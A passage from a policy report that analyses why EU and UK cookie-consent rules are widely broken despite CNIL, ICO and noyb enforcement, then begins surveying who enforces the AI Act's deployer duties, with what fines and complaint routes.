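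Cookie Gate's *CNIL's Fast-Track Fines*, a blog post by a company that sells consent software, puts the total for 2026 at 61 and the fines at €302,800. The post is inconsistent about whether that sum covers the 38 sanctions, for an average fine of about €8,000, or all 61, for an average of about €5,000. Small websites therefore face modest fines without the bad publicity that well-known companies face on top of their large fines.

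### The United Kingdom's 1,000 websites

The United Kingdom kept its cookie rule when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out to check the country's 1,000 most visited websites. It started with the top 200 and, by 23 January 2025, had raised concerns with 134 of them (ICO, 2025).

On 4 December the ICO (2025) announced that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test. Of these, 415 had passed without intervention and 564 had failed at first and then improved. The pass rate rose from 41.5% to 97.9% in under a year. The ICO sent failing sites a letter listing the faults, then investigated if nothing changed. In 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which warns of a formal order. It was still pursuing the remaining 21 sites.

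These results are better than any the CNIL or researchers have reported for a comparable group, and the ICO was assessing its own work. Its test was also narrower than those of the academic crawls, because it covered only advertising cookies, while Bouhoula and colleagues also counted analytics cookies. The ICO checked whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen or after a refusal, and whether rejecting was as easy as accepting.

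That difference probably explains much of the conflict with a private audit from 2026. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* reports that ALT Agency, a Birmingham web agency, opened 200 well-known British sites in a clean browser and found that 120 set analytics or marketing cookies before the visitor touched the banner. A site that loads an analytics cookie too early fails ALT's test but can pass the ICO's. Some sites may also have gone back to their old settings, a risk the ICO raised when it promised to keep testing. ALT may gain business from companies worried about their cookies.

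The campaign seems to have had less effect on sites the ICO never wrote to. In September 2026 Swansea University researchers audited 624 licensed British gambling sites, most of which are presumably too small for the top 1,000. The News International's *86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law* (2026) reports that 86% had at least one breach connected with their cookie banners and that 24% offered no way to switch off tracking. Counting every site with a single breach is a strict standard, but offering no way to refuse is a basic failure. The industry had also had a public warning in 2024, when the ICO acted against the company behind Sky Betting & Gaming.

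### A private campaign: noyb's complaints

In May 2021 the privacy group noyb sent complaints to more than 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, giving the operators a chance to correct the banners before it filed anything with an authority. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed their violations, according to Dimova and colleagues.

The 42% probably includes partial repairs. If 42% of 500 sites had become fully compliant, about 290 would have remained, but noyb filed 422 formal complaints that August. So in noyb's view, most of the sites it had contacted still broke the rules, even though many had improved something. Noyb lodged another 226 complaints in 2022.

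The effect also appears in independent data. Among the OneTrust banners that Dimova and colleagues studied, the share with a way to refuse rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022. The CNIL's decisions against Google and Facebook came in the middle of this period, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to noyb. Still, noyb got a substantial minority of operators to act within about three months, without any power to issue fines.

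### Do countries that enforce more have better banners?

If enforcement works, banners should be better in countries whose authorities are more active. Dimova and colleagues tested this in 23 countries, judging banners by the share that offered any way to refuse. They measured each authority's activity by the number of cookie cases in GDPRhub, noyb's public wiki of decisions, and by whether the authority had published guidance on banners.

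The number of cases correlated with compliance at r = 0.42 (p = 0.046). The coefficient r measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Guidance correlated more strongly, at r = 0.62 (p = 0.002). Squaring the coefficients shows that case numbers account statistically for about 18% of the variation between countries, and guidance for about 38%. In the 12 countries with dated guidance, an average of 38% of banners offered a refusal in September 2024, compared with 24% in the ten countries with none. (The Czech entry for guidance is "unknown".)

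Individual countries fit the pattern less well:

| Country | Banners with a way to refuse, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Fines recorded | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.61% | 15 | None | 2020 |
| Austria | 44.44% | 19 | None | 2023 |
| Spain | 43.24% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.74% | 0 | None | None |
| France | 41.98% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
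| Netherlands | 25.81% | 14 | €1.2 million | 2019 |
| Lithuania | 14.13% | 0 | None | None |

Denmark leads by a wide margin with no recorded fines. Its figure comes from only 66 sites, but Denmark also ranked first for "reject" buttons in the much larger crawl by Nouwens and colleagues. France, with by far the largest fines, is level with Slovakia, which has no recorded cases or guidance. Dimova and colleagues suggest that Slovak sites benefited from pressure elsewhere. National law may matter more, since Slovakia tightened its own cookie rule at the start of 2022. The Netherlands was the first to publish guidance but is still below average.

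These correlations cannot show that the authorities caused the difference. A country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website operators, and Dimova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine national attitudes to privacy, reputational risk or economic conditions. The 23 countries are also not independent of one another. When a French decision changes Google's banner in Poland, Polish compliance rises without any Polish enforcement, which makes enforcement look less effective than it is.

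The measures of enforcement are also crude. Dimova and colleagues counted every GDPRhub case whose summary contained the word "cookie", whether it concerned a missing button or something else, and whether it ended in a reprimand or a record fine. GDPRhub's coverage is uneven. It lists €645.3 million in fines for France, but the CNIL's total for 2020–2022 plus its two fines of September 2025 comes to €896 million.

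The calculation treated guidance as a yes-or-no variable. Austria's guidance dates from 2023, and its banners were already among the best on average over the six years. Italy counts as a country with guidance, although Dimova and colleagues point out that the Italian text discourages giving refusal an equal place beside acceptance. Published guidance is probably in part a sign of an authority that takes cookies seriously in other ways. The comparison covers only formal compliance, so Danish or French sites may honour a refusal no more often than Lithuanian ones.

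### What happened in France, and when

Following one country over time avoids some of these problems, because France's wealth and attitudes to privacy changed little between 2020 and 2022 while its enforcement changed a lot. Dimova and colleagues found that refusal options became markedly more common after the decisions against Google and Facebook, but not after the CNIL issued its recommendation or after the period for adapting ended in March 2021. In March 2022, 16.08% more French sites complied, and another 21.69% did so by September. Dimova and colleagues suggest that some operators acted at once and others waited until Google announced a new banner in April.

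French operators had therefore known what the CNIL wanted for more than a year, and many acted only after others were fined for ignoring it. On this evidence, guidance without penalties did little, even though guidance had the stronger correlation across countries. Both findings can be right if guidance works mainly where operators expect the authority to enforce it. Spain, whose authority had by far the most cases, is consistent with that. Spanish banners were close to the European average over the whole period, but they were among the best by September 2024, after the authority published its third set of guidance.

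The French evidence is limited, though, because only 81 French sites had a banner at every date, so each of the two jumps probably amounts to fewer than twenty sites. The CNIL also sent a third wave of orders in December 2021, the same month as the Google and Facebook decisions, and refusal options spread across Europe during 2022. Dimova and colleagues name noyb's complaints as another likely cause of the spread across Europe.

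The CNIL's own evaluation adds some evidence about what sites did, beyond how their banners looked. Its laboratory monitored the 1,000 most popular sites in France from January 2021 to August 2022 and counted the third-party cookies set before the visitor did anything. The share of sites with more than six such cookies fell from 24% to 12%, and the share with none rose from 20% to 29%. The CNIL did not test whether the remaining cookies were lawful, and it had no comparison group abroad, but changing the look of a banner could not by itself have produced these results.

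After two years of guidance, orders and fines, about seven in ten of the most popular French sites still set at least one third-party cookie before users made any choice.

### Why banner suppliers changed so little

Suppliers of consent management platforms might seem to be the most efficient target for a regulator. In the sample that Dimova and colleagues followed, the share of sites using such a platform grew from 11.60% in 2018 to 40.29% in 2024. If one supplier built a permanent "reject" option into its banner, thousands of sites would comply at once.

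No major supplier of cookie banners pushed all its customers to comply. Dimova and colleagues would expect about 90% of a supplier's sites to offer a way to refuse if it had, but in 2024, 55.16% of sites with a Cookiebot banner and 49.19% of those with OneTrust did. The figure was 13.39% for the free tool Cookies Consent and 26.69% for banners that did not come from a known supplier.

Dimova and colleagues also compared each supplier's new customers with its existing ones. If suppliers had improved their default settings after the French decisions, the new customers should have had clearly better banners, but the data showed no such effect. Refusal options spread at a similar pace on sites with and without a supplier. They conclude that website owners made most of the changes and that suppliers responded little to regulators.

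One reason is that authorities usually pursue the website rather than the supplier of its consent banner. Suppliers have a commercial motive to keep consent rates high, and some offer customers tools to test which banner design gets the most people to accept. Yet many of the website owners held responsible do not know which technologies run on their own pages and rely on the supplier's defaults.

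The British campaign suggests suppliers do respond when a regulator approaches them directly. The ICO dealt with the platforms that serve nearly 80% of the top 500 British sites, and reports that they made significant changes so that their banner options comply by default. Dimova and colleagues' data end in September 2024, before that campaign started, so they do not conflict with the ICO's account. The ICO has not separated the effect of the new defaults from that of its letters, and site owners can still change the defaults.

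## Why has non-compliance with the cookie rules lasted?

A website funded by advertising can earn thousands of euros a year by tracking people who have not consented, while its expected fine is well under €100 a year. If firms considered only money, hardly any such site would follow the cookie rule. Many follow at least part of it, so other motives must matter too. Some firms put up a consent banner but change little about their tracking.

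### Compliance as a calculation

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a choice. People compare the gain from an offence with the penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On this model, a firm obeys the cookie rule when

C + G < p × F + L

C is the yearly cost of running a proper consent system, and G is the revenue the firm gives up by obeying. On the other side, p is the chance of a penalty in a given year, F is its size, and L is the other losses the firm expects from a breach, such as bad publicity.

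*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) applies the same reasoning to companies that track people online. A 1% chance of a €1 million fine is an expected loss of €10,000, so a breach that earns more than that is profitable on average. The work also cites a warning from environmental law that a fine set too low can have "a perverse learning effect", because a polluter who pays it learns that the breach was worth the fine.

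### A website with 100,000 regular users

*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) estimates that a large German publisher earns an average of €0.24 a month in advertising from each regular user it can track. At that rate, a French news site with 100,000 regular users a month would earn €288,000 a year if it tracked them all.

The share of users a site may lawfully track depends on what they click. Commanders Act's *Privacy Barometer 2025* (2025) covers more than 1,300 French banners, though the company has a commercial interest in consent rates. Among visitors who made a choice, 78% accepted, but nearly 40% of desktop visitors made none. At those rates, about 47 of every 100 desktop visitors accept, 13 refuse and 40 do nothing. Doing nothing is not consent, so the site may track only the 47 who accept.

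Estimates of how much less revenue an untracked user brings in vary widely. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues list four studies, with results from 5.7% to 52%, and use 18% themselves. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi describe a newer field experiment with more than 5,000 publishers in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* According to MediaCat's *Study*, the experiment found that revenue fell by 29.1% without cookies.

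| Revenue lost per untracked user | Yearly gain from ignoring refusals (13% of users) | Yearly gain from tracking everyone (53% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (lowest estimate) | €2,100 | €8,700 |
| 18% (used by Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues) | €6,700 | €27,500 |
| 29.1% (field experiment) | €10,900 | €44,400 |
| 52% (highest estimate) | €19,500 | €79,400 |

The 52% is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures what advertisers pay rather than what publishers receive. The site's loss also depends on the consent rate. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 25.4% of visitors accepted all cookies and 68% ignored or closed the banner. With those figures and an 18% loss per user, obeying the rule would cost the site about €38,700 a year.

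On the penalty side, the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports that it sanctioned 21 entities over cookies and other trackers in 2025. Assume that they came from a pool of only 10,000 French websites. The real number of sites bound by the rule is certainly much higher, so this assumption overstates the risk. The chance of a sanction is then 21 in 10,000, or 0.21% a year. With the €20,000 maximum of the simplified procedure, the expected fine is:

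0.0021 × €20,000 = €42

These fines are anonymous, so they do almost no damage to a site's reputation. With an 18% loss per user, the gain from ignoring refusals is about 160 times the expected fine. A €20,000 fine would deter the site only if it had about a one-in-three chance of being fined each year. The same fine would not deter a site that tracks everyone, even if it came every year.

Under the ordinary procedure, the CNIL can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue. PPC Land reports that the CNIL fined the French publisher of *Vanity Fair* €750,000. At the same 0.21% chance of being fined, the expected cost of a fine that size is €1,575, and the CNIL would be unlikely to impose one on a site that earns €288,000 a year from advertising.

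The gain could be much smaller than the table suggests. The €0.24 figure comes from two leading German publishers between 2014 and 2016, and covers only users who visited on at least five days in a month. A lesser-known site probably earns less per visitor, and some advertising companies may pay less for users who have refused. But even a tenth of €6,700 is about 16 times the expected fine. A smaller site can also wait for an order to comply, which the CNIL usually sends before it fines such operators. If the site obeys the order, it keeps what it has already earned.

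The largest companies face a higher risk of being fined. The CNIL fined Google over cookies three times in five years, so Google has reason to expect another fine if it breaks the rule in France. According to a CNIL official quoted by MLex, "there is a change in the behavior of large platforms" as the penalties begin to hurt.

### Why many sites comply anyway, and others only appear to

Researchers find much more compliance than the calculation predicts. Roughly a third of the sites with a "reject" button honour it, and hundreds of popular British sites changed their banners after a letter from the regulator. Some operators probably overestimate the risk of a fine. Others have little to gain from breaking the rule, such as a local club whose site collects visitor statistics but carries no advertising, and may break it only because nobody has explained it.

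Firms also comply out of duty, from habit or because their competitors do. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* argues that for some firms public shaming is worse than a fine. Shaming works poorly on advertising networks, though, because people can't boycott a company when they don't know which websites use it. The paper concludes that the best remedy depends on a firm's intentions and knowledge, because information helps firms that don't know the rule but doesn't stop those that break it on purpose.

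Another explanation is that companies can adopt visible signs of compliance without protecting privacy. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which did not specify what a fair workplace had to look like. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. Judges later began to treat these structures as evidence of fairness. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, and the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman has argued that the same thing is happening in privacy law, where policies, assessments and consent notices are replacing actual protection.

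Cookie banners often fail to stop tracking when users refuse or withdraw consent. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that tracking increased on 62% of 602 sites after researchers refused cookies. Some of that increase may come from the page staying open longer, but a working refusal should not add trackers. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found that advertising or analytics cookies remained on 57.5% of 120 sites after a user accepted cookies and later withdrew consent.

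Non-compliance has lasted partly for technical reasons. As Yu and colleagues point out, a site typically sends advertising companies the same request whether or not the visitor consents, adds a note recording any refusal, and relies on the companies to discard the data. A site can therefore break the law without anyone there deciding to, which makes this kind of breach hard to fit into Becker's model.

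The last step Edelman describes, in which the authorities accept the outward form of compliance as proof of compliance, has not happened with cookies. The CNIL fined Shein even though its banner had a "Reject all" button. An authority that checked only for the button would come close to taking that step.

The evidence doesn't settle which account is better. A missing button is easier to spot than one that does nothing, so a calculating firm would also fix the banner first. The most popular sites offer a "reject" button most often but honour it least, which slightly favours the view that firms are calculating.

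### Nine conditions

The table lists nine features of the cookie rule and its enforcement that affect the model's calculations and, for each, the condition that favours compliance. Some of these features also make it easier to comply in form without changing conduct.

| Condition | Compliance is likelier when |
|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | outsiders can detect it cheaply |
| Gain from a breach | obeying costs little revenue |
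| Number of duty-holders | the authority can check a large share of them |
| Organised complainants | groups collect evidence and bring cases |
| Clarity of the rule | firms can tell what they have to do |
| Suppliers' default settings | a bought-in product complies without adjustment |
| Regulator capacity | staff can handle many cases at once |
| Size and speed of penalties | fines exceed the gain and arrive soon |
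| Expected change in the rule | firms expect the rule to stay as it is |

### Visible breaches that pay

The visibility of violations is the one condition that clearly favours compliance with the cookie rule. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the rule is an entry point for French investigations because the CNIL can check it online fairly easily. The CNIL fined the health website Doctissimo for breaking the cookie rule and four provisions of the GDPR, including those on data security and storage periods, which are much harder to check from outside. The check can be quick. The CNIL (2020) ordered an online investigation of google.fr on 15 March 2020, carried it out the next day and decided on a fine that December.

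Visitors can't detect violations nearly as easily as investigators can. When a visitor clicks "reject", the banner disappears whether or not the tracking stops, and checking takes software and some skill.

Websites have a strong financial incentive to break the rules, partly because of how advertisers spend. Gu and colleagues analysed a field experiment in which some Chrome users had third-party cookies, some had none, and others had Privacy Sandbox, a set of Google tools for targeting adverts without those cookies. Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the revenue lost without third-party cookies, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* The UK's competition authority also found that revenue per advert was about 30% lower without third-party cookies, even with Google's tools, PPC Land reports. Google had planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome,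 which would have ended much of this tracking without action by regulators. It dropped the plan, and 75% of websites still use such cookies, according to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026).

These experiments measure the loss when advertisers can still move their money to people who remain trackable. A site that obeys the rule while its competitors break it is in the same position. If every site obeyed, advertisers would have fewer places to go, and the loss would probably be smaller. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) argues that tracking may even reduce some publishers' income in the long run, because an advertising network that recognises a newspaper's reader can show them the same advert on an obscure site where space is cheaper. Publishers as a group might therefore gain from strict enforcement even though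 each one gains from breaking the rule.

### Too many websites for one regulator

The CNIL took 259 decisions in 2025, including 83 sanctions and 143 orders to comply. It also enforced rules unrelated to cookies. It sanctioned 16 organisations over video surveillance of employees, 14 over weak data security and 14 for failing to answer its requests. At 21 tracker cases a year, it would need more than 400 years to sanction 10,000 websites once each.

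Fines can influence firms that do not receive them, as the French banners of 2022 suggest. A regulator can also reach more sites with cheaper methods, such as the British tests and letters. Capacity therefore depends on the method as well as staff numbers, and few authorities have tried the British method on that scale.

Individual visitors do little to enforce the rules, because a tracking cookie does each of them only a small harm that they can't see. They notice the banners, which they see every day. In a German survey of about 1,000 internet users, which *Senseful Consense* cites, 76% found cookie banners annoying. Organised groups such as noyb and PURR do most of the work of turning breaches into cases. They have few staff and choose targets that will set an example, so the owner of an unknown website with a faulty banner has little reason to worry about them.

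Penalties also fall mainly on the largest companies. Google's and Shein's fines made up about 98% of the total that the CNIL imposed on all subjects in 2025 (€475 million of €486.8 million). Penalties can also take years. The CNIL ordered *Vanity Fair*'s publisher to comply in 2021 but did not fine it until 2025. A website that earns €27,500 a year from tracking everyone would take in more than €80,000 during the 37 months that the Fnac case lasted, four times the maximum fine under the simplified procedure.

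### Unclear rules and awkward defaults

France and Italy have given websites conflicting advice about the same EU rule. In practice, the French authority, the CNIL, wants a "reject" button beside "accept" on the first screen. The Italian authority discourages this and lets visitors refuse by closing the banner with an X. A company with customers in both countries has to run two banners or go against one authority's advice.

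Advice has also changed within France. According to the law firm Hunton, the CNIL replaced its 2013 recommendation with new guidelines in July 2019 and revised them in October 2020, while the wording of the French cookie provision stayed the same. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, complains that the CNIL punishes first and publishes its recommendations afterwards, leaving companies to infer the rules. The CNIL responds that it has publicised the cookie rules for years and that the companies it sanctioned must have known about them.

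The basic duty not to track people who refuse is clear, so unclear rules can explain a badly designed banner much better than they can explain a "reject" button that does nothing. Hogan Lovells has a point that the rules are unclear on newer questions, such as what a banner must tell people about cookie walls.

Operators who rely on a banner supplier depend on its default settings. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* compared 2,386 suppliers' banners with banners that sites had built themselves. About 40% of the suppliers' banners made users go through a settings menu to refuse everything, while more than 90% of the home-made ones had a direct "reject" button. The sample included only banners that the crawler had managed to refuse, so it left out the many home-made banners with no such option. The results are therefore consistent with the finding that suppliers' banners offer a refusal more often,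 even though refusing tends to take more effort on them.

### Pay or consent

Some publishers have found a possibly lawful way to keep tracking nearly everyone. Their banners make visitors accept tracking, pay for a subscription or leave. The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* introduced the first prominent banner of this kind in May 2018. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues found that the practice spread quickly after April 2021, when the CNIL's period for adapting to its new guidelines ended. Eight French publishers, four of them owned by one company, adopted such banners almost at once. By November 2022, 20% of the 50 most visited French publishers and 18% of their German counterparts used them.

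Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser (2023), in *Thou Shalt Not Reject*, found pay-or-consent banners on 8.5% of Germany's 1,000 most popular websites, up from 4.7% in an earlier 2022 study. Visitors who accepted received a median of 43 tracking cookies, compared with one on sites with ordinary banners.

Hardly anybody pays. At a large German news publisher, about 99% of users who made a choice accepted tracking. Traffic at seven German publishers did not fall measurably in the six weeks after the change. For a site with one million users, Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues calculated that advertising with an ordinary banner brings in €232,000 a month and the pay-or-consent version €270,000, an increase of 16.4%. They attribute the increase to tracking more users, but their own figures point elsewhere:

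- Users who would have refused but now accept tracking: 190,000 × (€0.24 − €0.20) = €7,600
- Users who would have refused but now pay: 10,000 × (€3.24 − €0.20) = €30,400

Four-fifths of the extra income comes from the 1% who pay. The average subscription costs €3.24 a month, more than 13 times what a publisher earns from advertising to a tracked user. A small website without loyal readers could not count on subscription income, which may be why the practice is most common among news publishers.

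The authorities in Austria, Denmark, France and Germany have signalled that they accept the pay-or-consent model if the price is reasonable, but Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues found that none had defined a reasonable price. Critics such as noyb doubt that consent is free when refusing costs money. If the model is lawful, a publisher that was breaking the rules can start complying while tracking more people than before.

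### A rule that may soon change

Firms have less reason to invest in complying with a rule they expect legislators to replace. In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the cookie directive. It was pending for eight years, until the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because the EU institutions could not agree.

Attempts to replace banners with a browser setting have repeatedly failed. More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced "Do Not Track", a signal that the advertising industry ignored. The European Parliament later tried to make a similar signal binding through the ePrivacy reform but failed because of industry resistance (Dachwitz 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*). Germany created a legal framework for services that manage consent on users' behalf, but it lets trackers ignore those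 services' signals.

The Digital Omnibus on data, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, revived the idea. Its Article 88a would have moved the cookie rule into the GDPR, and Article 88b would have obliged websites to respect automatic signals from a browser, with an exception for news media. These signals would have changed the incentives considerably, because users could have refused cookies regardless of how each site designed its banner. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that both articles would have simplified compliance and improved the economics of businesses that depend on advertising.

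Germany and France opposed the signal, warning of harm to the European economy. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which strikes out both articles (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Consent would remain under the ePrivacy Directive, with a closed list of six exempt purposes, including audience measurement and measuring adverts that match only the page a person is reading. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

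The European Parliament has no position yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) describes its two lead negotiators as far apart. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and aim to reach a position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that.

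This kind of uncertainty may plausibly delay compliance, but the evidence is thin. Refusal options spread fastest in 2022, while the ePrivacy Regulation was still pending, so enforcement seems to have mattered more than the prospect of reform. Waiting for reform would also not have protected every firm. The blog datenschutz-notizen applied the proposed reform to one of the CNIL's cases and concluded that it might have excused about two of the six unlawful cookies.

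The reform could still raise the compliance rate even if no website changes its practices, because the Council's text would legalize some of the analytics cookies that crawls now count as violations.

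## Who enforces the deployer duties, and with what powers?

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act against nearly all deployers. They can fine large companies more than the CNIL can over cookies, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. However, in June 2026, ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had finished appointing these authorities. No inspection or fine of a deployer under the Act seems to have become public between August and early December 2026.

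### National authorities and the AI Office

The AI Act takes much of its enforcement system from product safety law. Market surveillance authorities traditionally check goods such as toys and machinery, using powers in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Article 74 of the AI Act extends those powers to AI systems and to everyone with duties under the Act. An authority can therefore demand documents from a deployer, inspect its premises and open an investigation on its own initiative.

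A country may appoint one authority or several. The Act also assigns some deployers to specialised bodies.

| Deployer | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Most companies and public bodies | The national market surveillance authority |
| Banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms that use high-risk AI in their financial services | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| Police, border and asylum authorities, and users of high-risk AI in justice and elections | The data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions |
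| Users of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Normally the authority that already supervises the product |
| EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Deployers that also provide a system within the AI Office's remit, or belong to the provider's group | The AI Office |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a limited role in enforcing the deployer duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, and order them to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. These powers cover the companies that develop the models, not the businesses that use them.

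The Digital Omnibus on AI also made the Office solely responsible for two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. National authorities remain responsible for some of these, such as systems for critical infrastructure and those that financial institutions provide for their financial services. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

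In both groups, the Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If Google used a recruitment tool that it had built on its own Gemini model, the Office would supervise Google as both provider and deployer. A marketing agency that makes a deepfake with a Google tool and fails to label it would answer to its national authority. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system in the Office's remit can ask the Office to assess it. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

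The Office also has few people for its main task. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even a much larger team would not change who supervises an ordinary employer or shop.

For a deployer operating in several countries, enforcement of the AI Act resembles that of the cookie rule more than that of the GDPR. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that data protection authorities must cooperate through the one-stop shop in cross-border GDPR cases. The AI Act has no equivalent lead authority for ordinary deployers, so a retailer that uses the same hiring software in five countries may have to deal with five authorities. Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that this division could make enforcement uneven.

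Under the Act, an authority that restricts an AI system that presents a risk must notify the other authorities and the Commission. If nobody objects within three months, the other authorities must take suitable measures too. This procedure works for a defective system that many organisations use, but it is much less useful against an employer that runs a sound system with nobody competent to oversee it.

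### Fines, and the duties without a fixed ceiling

Article 99 sets maximum fines for certain breaches and leaves the rest to national law. The amended text, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, has these ceilings:

| Breach | Ceiling for a large company | Ceiling for a small firm with €2 million in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €140,000 |
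| Duties for high-risk systems (Article 26); notices and labels (Article 50) | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | €60,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | €20,000 |
| AI literacy (Article 4); fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27); explanation of decisions (Article 86) | Left to national law | Left to national law |

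For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms, except where they use banned AI.

The rule makes a great difference for the smallest firms. The news site in the earlier calculation could earn €288,000 a year from advertising. If it had no other income, an authority could fine it at most 3% of that, or €8,640, for an unlabelled deepfake. That is less than half the maximum under the CNIL's simplified procedure for cookies. Large companies thus face heavier fines under the AI Act than under the cookie rule, while the smallest firms face lighter ones.

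The Act sets maximum fines for a list of breaches, but breaches of Articles 4 and 27 are not on it. Article 99(1) still requires member states to lay down penalties for them, as for any infringement of the Act. Each country chooses the amount, and may rely on warnings or other non-monetary measures. The maximum penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment could therefore differ between Finland and Italy, as penalties for breaking cookie rules do.

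Article 75c makes an exception for companies under the AI Office by applying the ceiling of €15 million or 3% to any breach, including those that Article 99 does not list. A technology company that neglects its employees' AI literacy could apparently face an EU-wide ceiling, while the consequences for a bakery that does the same depend on national law.

Member states also decide how far authorities may fine public bodies. This matters most for Article 27, since most of the deployers it covers are public bodies or provide public services. In a country that exempts its public sector from fines, a city council that never assessed its welfare software would risk at most an order or a reprimand. Among public bodies, only the EU's own institutions have fixed ceilings on fines, of €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches.

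When setting a fine, authorities have to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the firm's size and whether it acted on purpose. They can also consider the money the firm gained or saved from the breach. This could help where fines for tracking are smaller than the income from it, though the fine still cannot exceed the legal maximum. Another factor is whether a different authority has already fined the firm for the same conduct under another law, such as the GDPR.

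### How an authority learns of a breach

An authority can start with an inspection, but it must first choose which deployer to inspect, and most breaches of Article 26 are not visible to the public.

Deployers will supply some information themselves. Under Article 26 they must report serious incidents, and under Article 27 they must notify the authority of their fundamental rights impact assessments. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The notifications will give authorities a list of organisations that carried out an assessment, but authorities will need another source, such as procurement records or a complaint, to find those that didn't.

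Employees may be the best source of evidence on whether deployers meet their internal duties. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, so the law protects someone from retaliation for reporting that the official "human overseer" approves every recommendation without reading it.

#### Complaints

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the breach did not affect them. A GDPR complaint normally concerns the complainant's own data, so groups such as noyb usually act on behalf of a named person. Under the AI Act, a campaign group could report an unlabelled deepfake in its own name.

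After filing, however, a complainant has weaker rights under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a person can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not report on its progress or outcome within three months. Article 85 of the AI Act only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its market surveillance and to handle them under its own procedures. It sets no deadline and creates no remedy against an authority that does nothing.

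Article 85 leaves other remedies intact, so a complainant may be able to sue an inactive authority under national administrative law. Someone whose personal data the AI system processed can also complain under the GDPR, which gives complainants stronger rights. That would help many job applicants and borrowers, but not a reader who notices an unlabelled article. The Fnac and Google cases showed that authorities can be slow even when complainants have a right to go to court.

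Complainants also need to find the right authority. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool, but 高 reports that it covers only matters in the Office's exclusive remit. A complaint about an ordinary employer or shop has to go to a national authority, if there is one.

#### Requests for an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

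Such an explanation could show a rejected borrower part of what happens inside the bank, and it would be useful evidence for a complaint. But the borrower has to suspect that AI was involved or have received the notice that Article 26 requires. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides for the same explanation.

The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk only apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect until then. The exemption for older systems whose design has not changed probably limits the right after that date too, because that exemption covers the whole Act apart from the bans.

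#### Fundamental rights bodies and consumer groups

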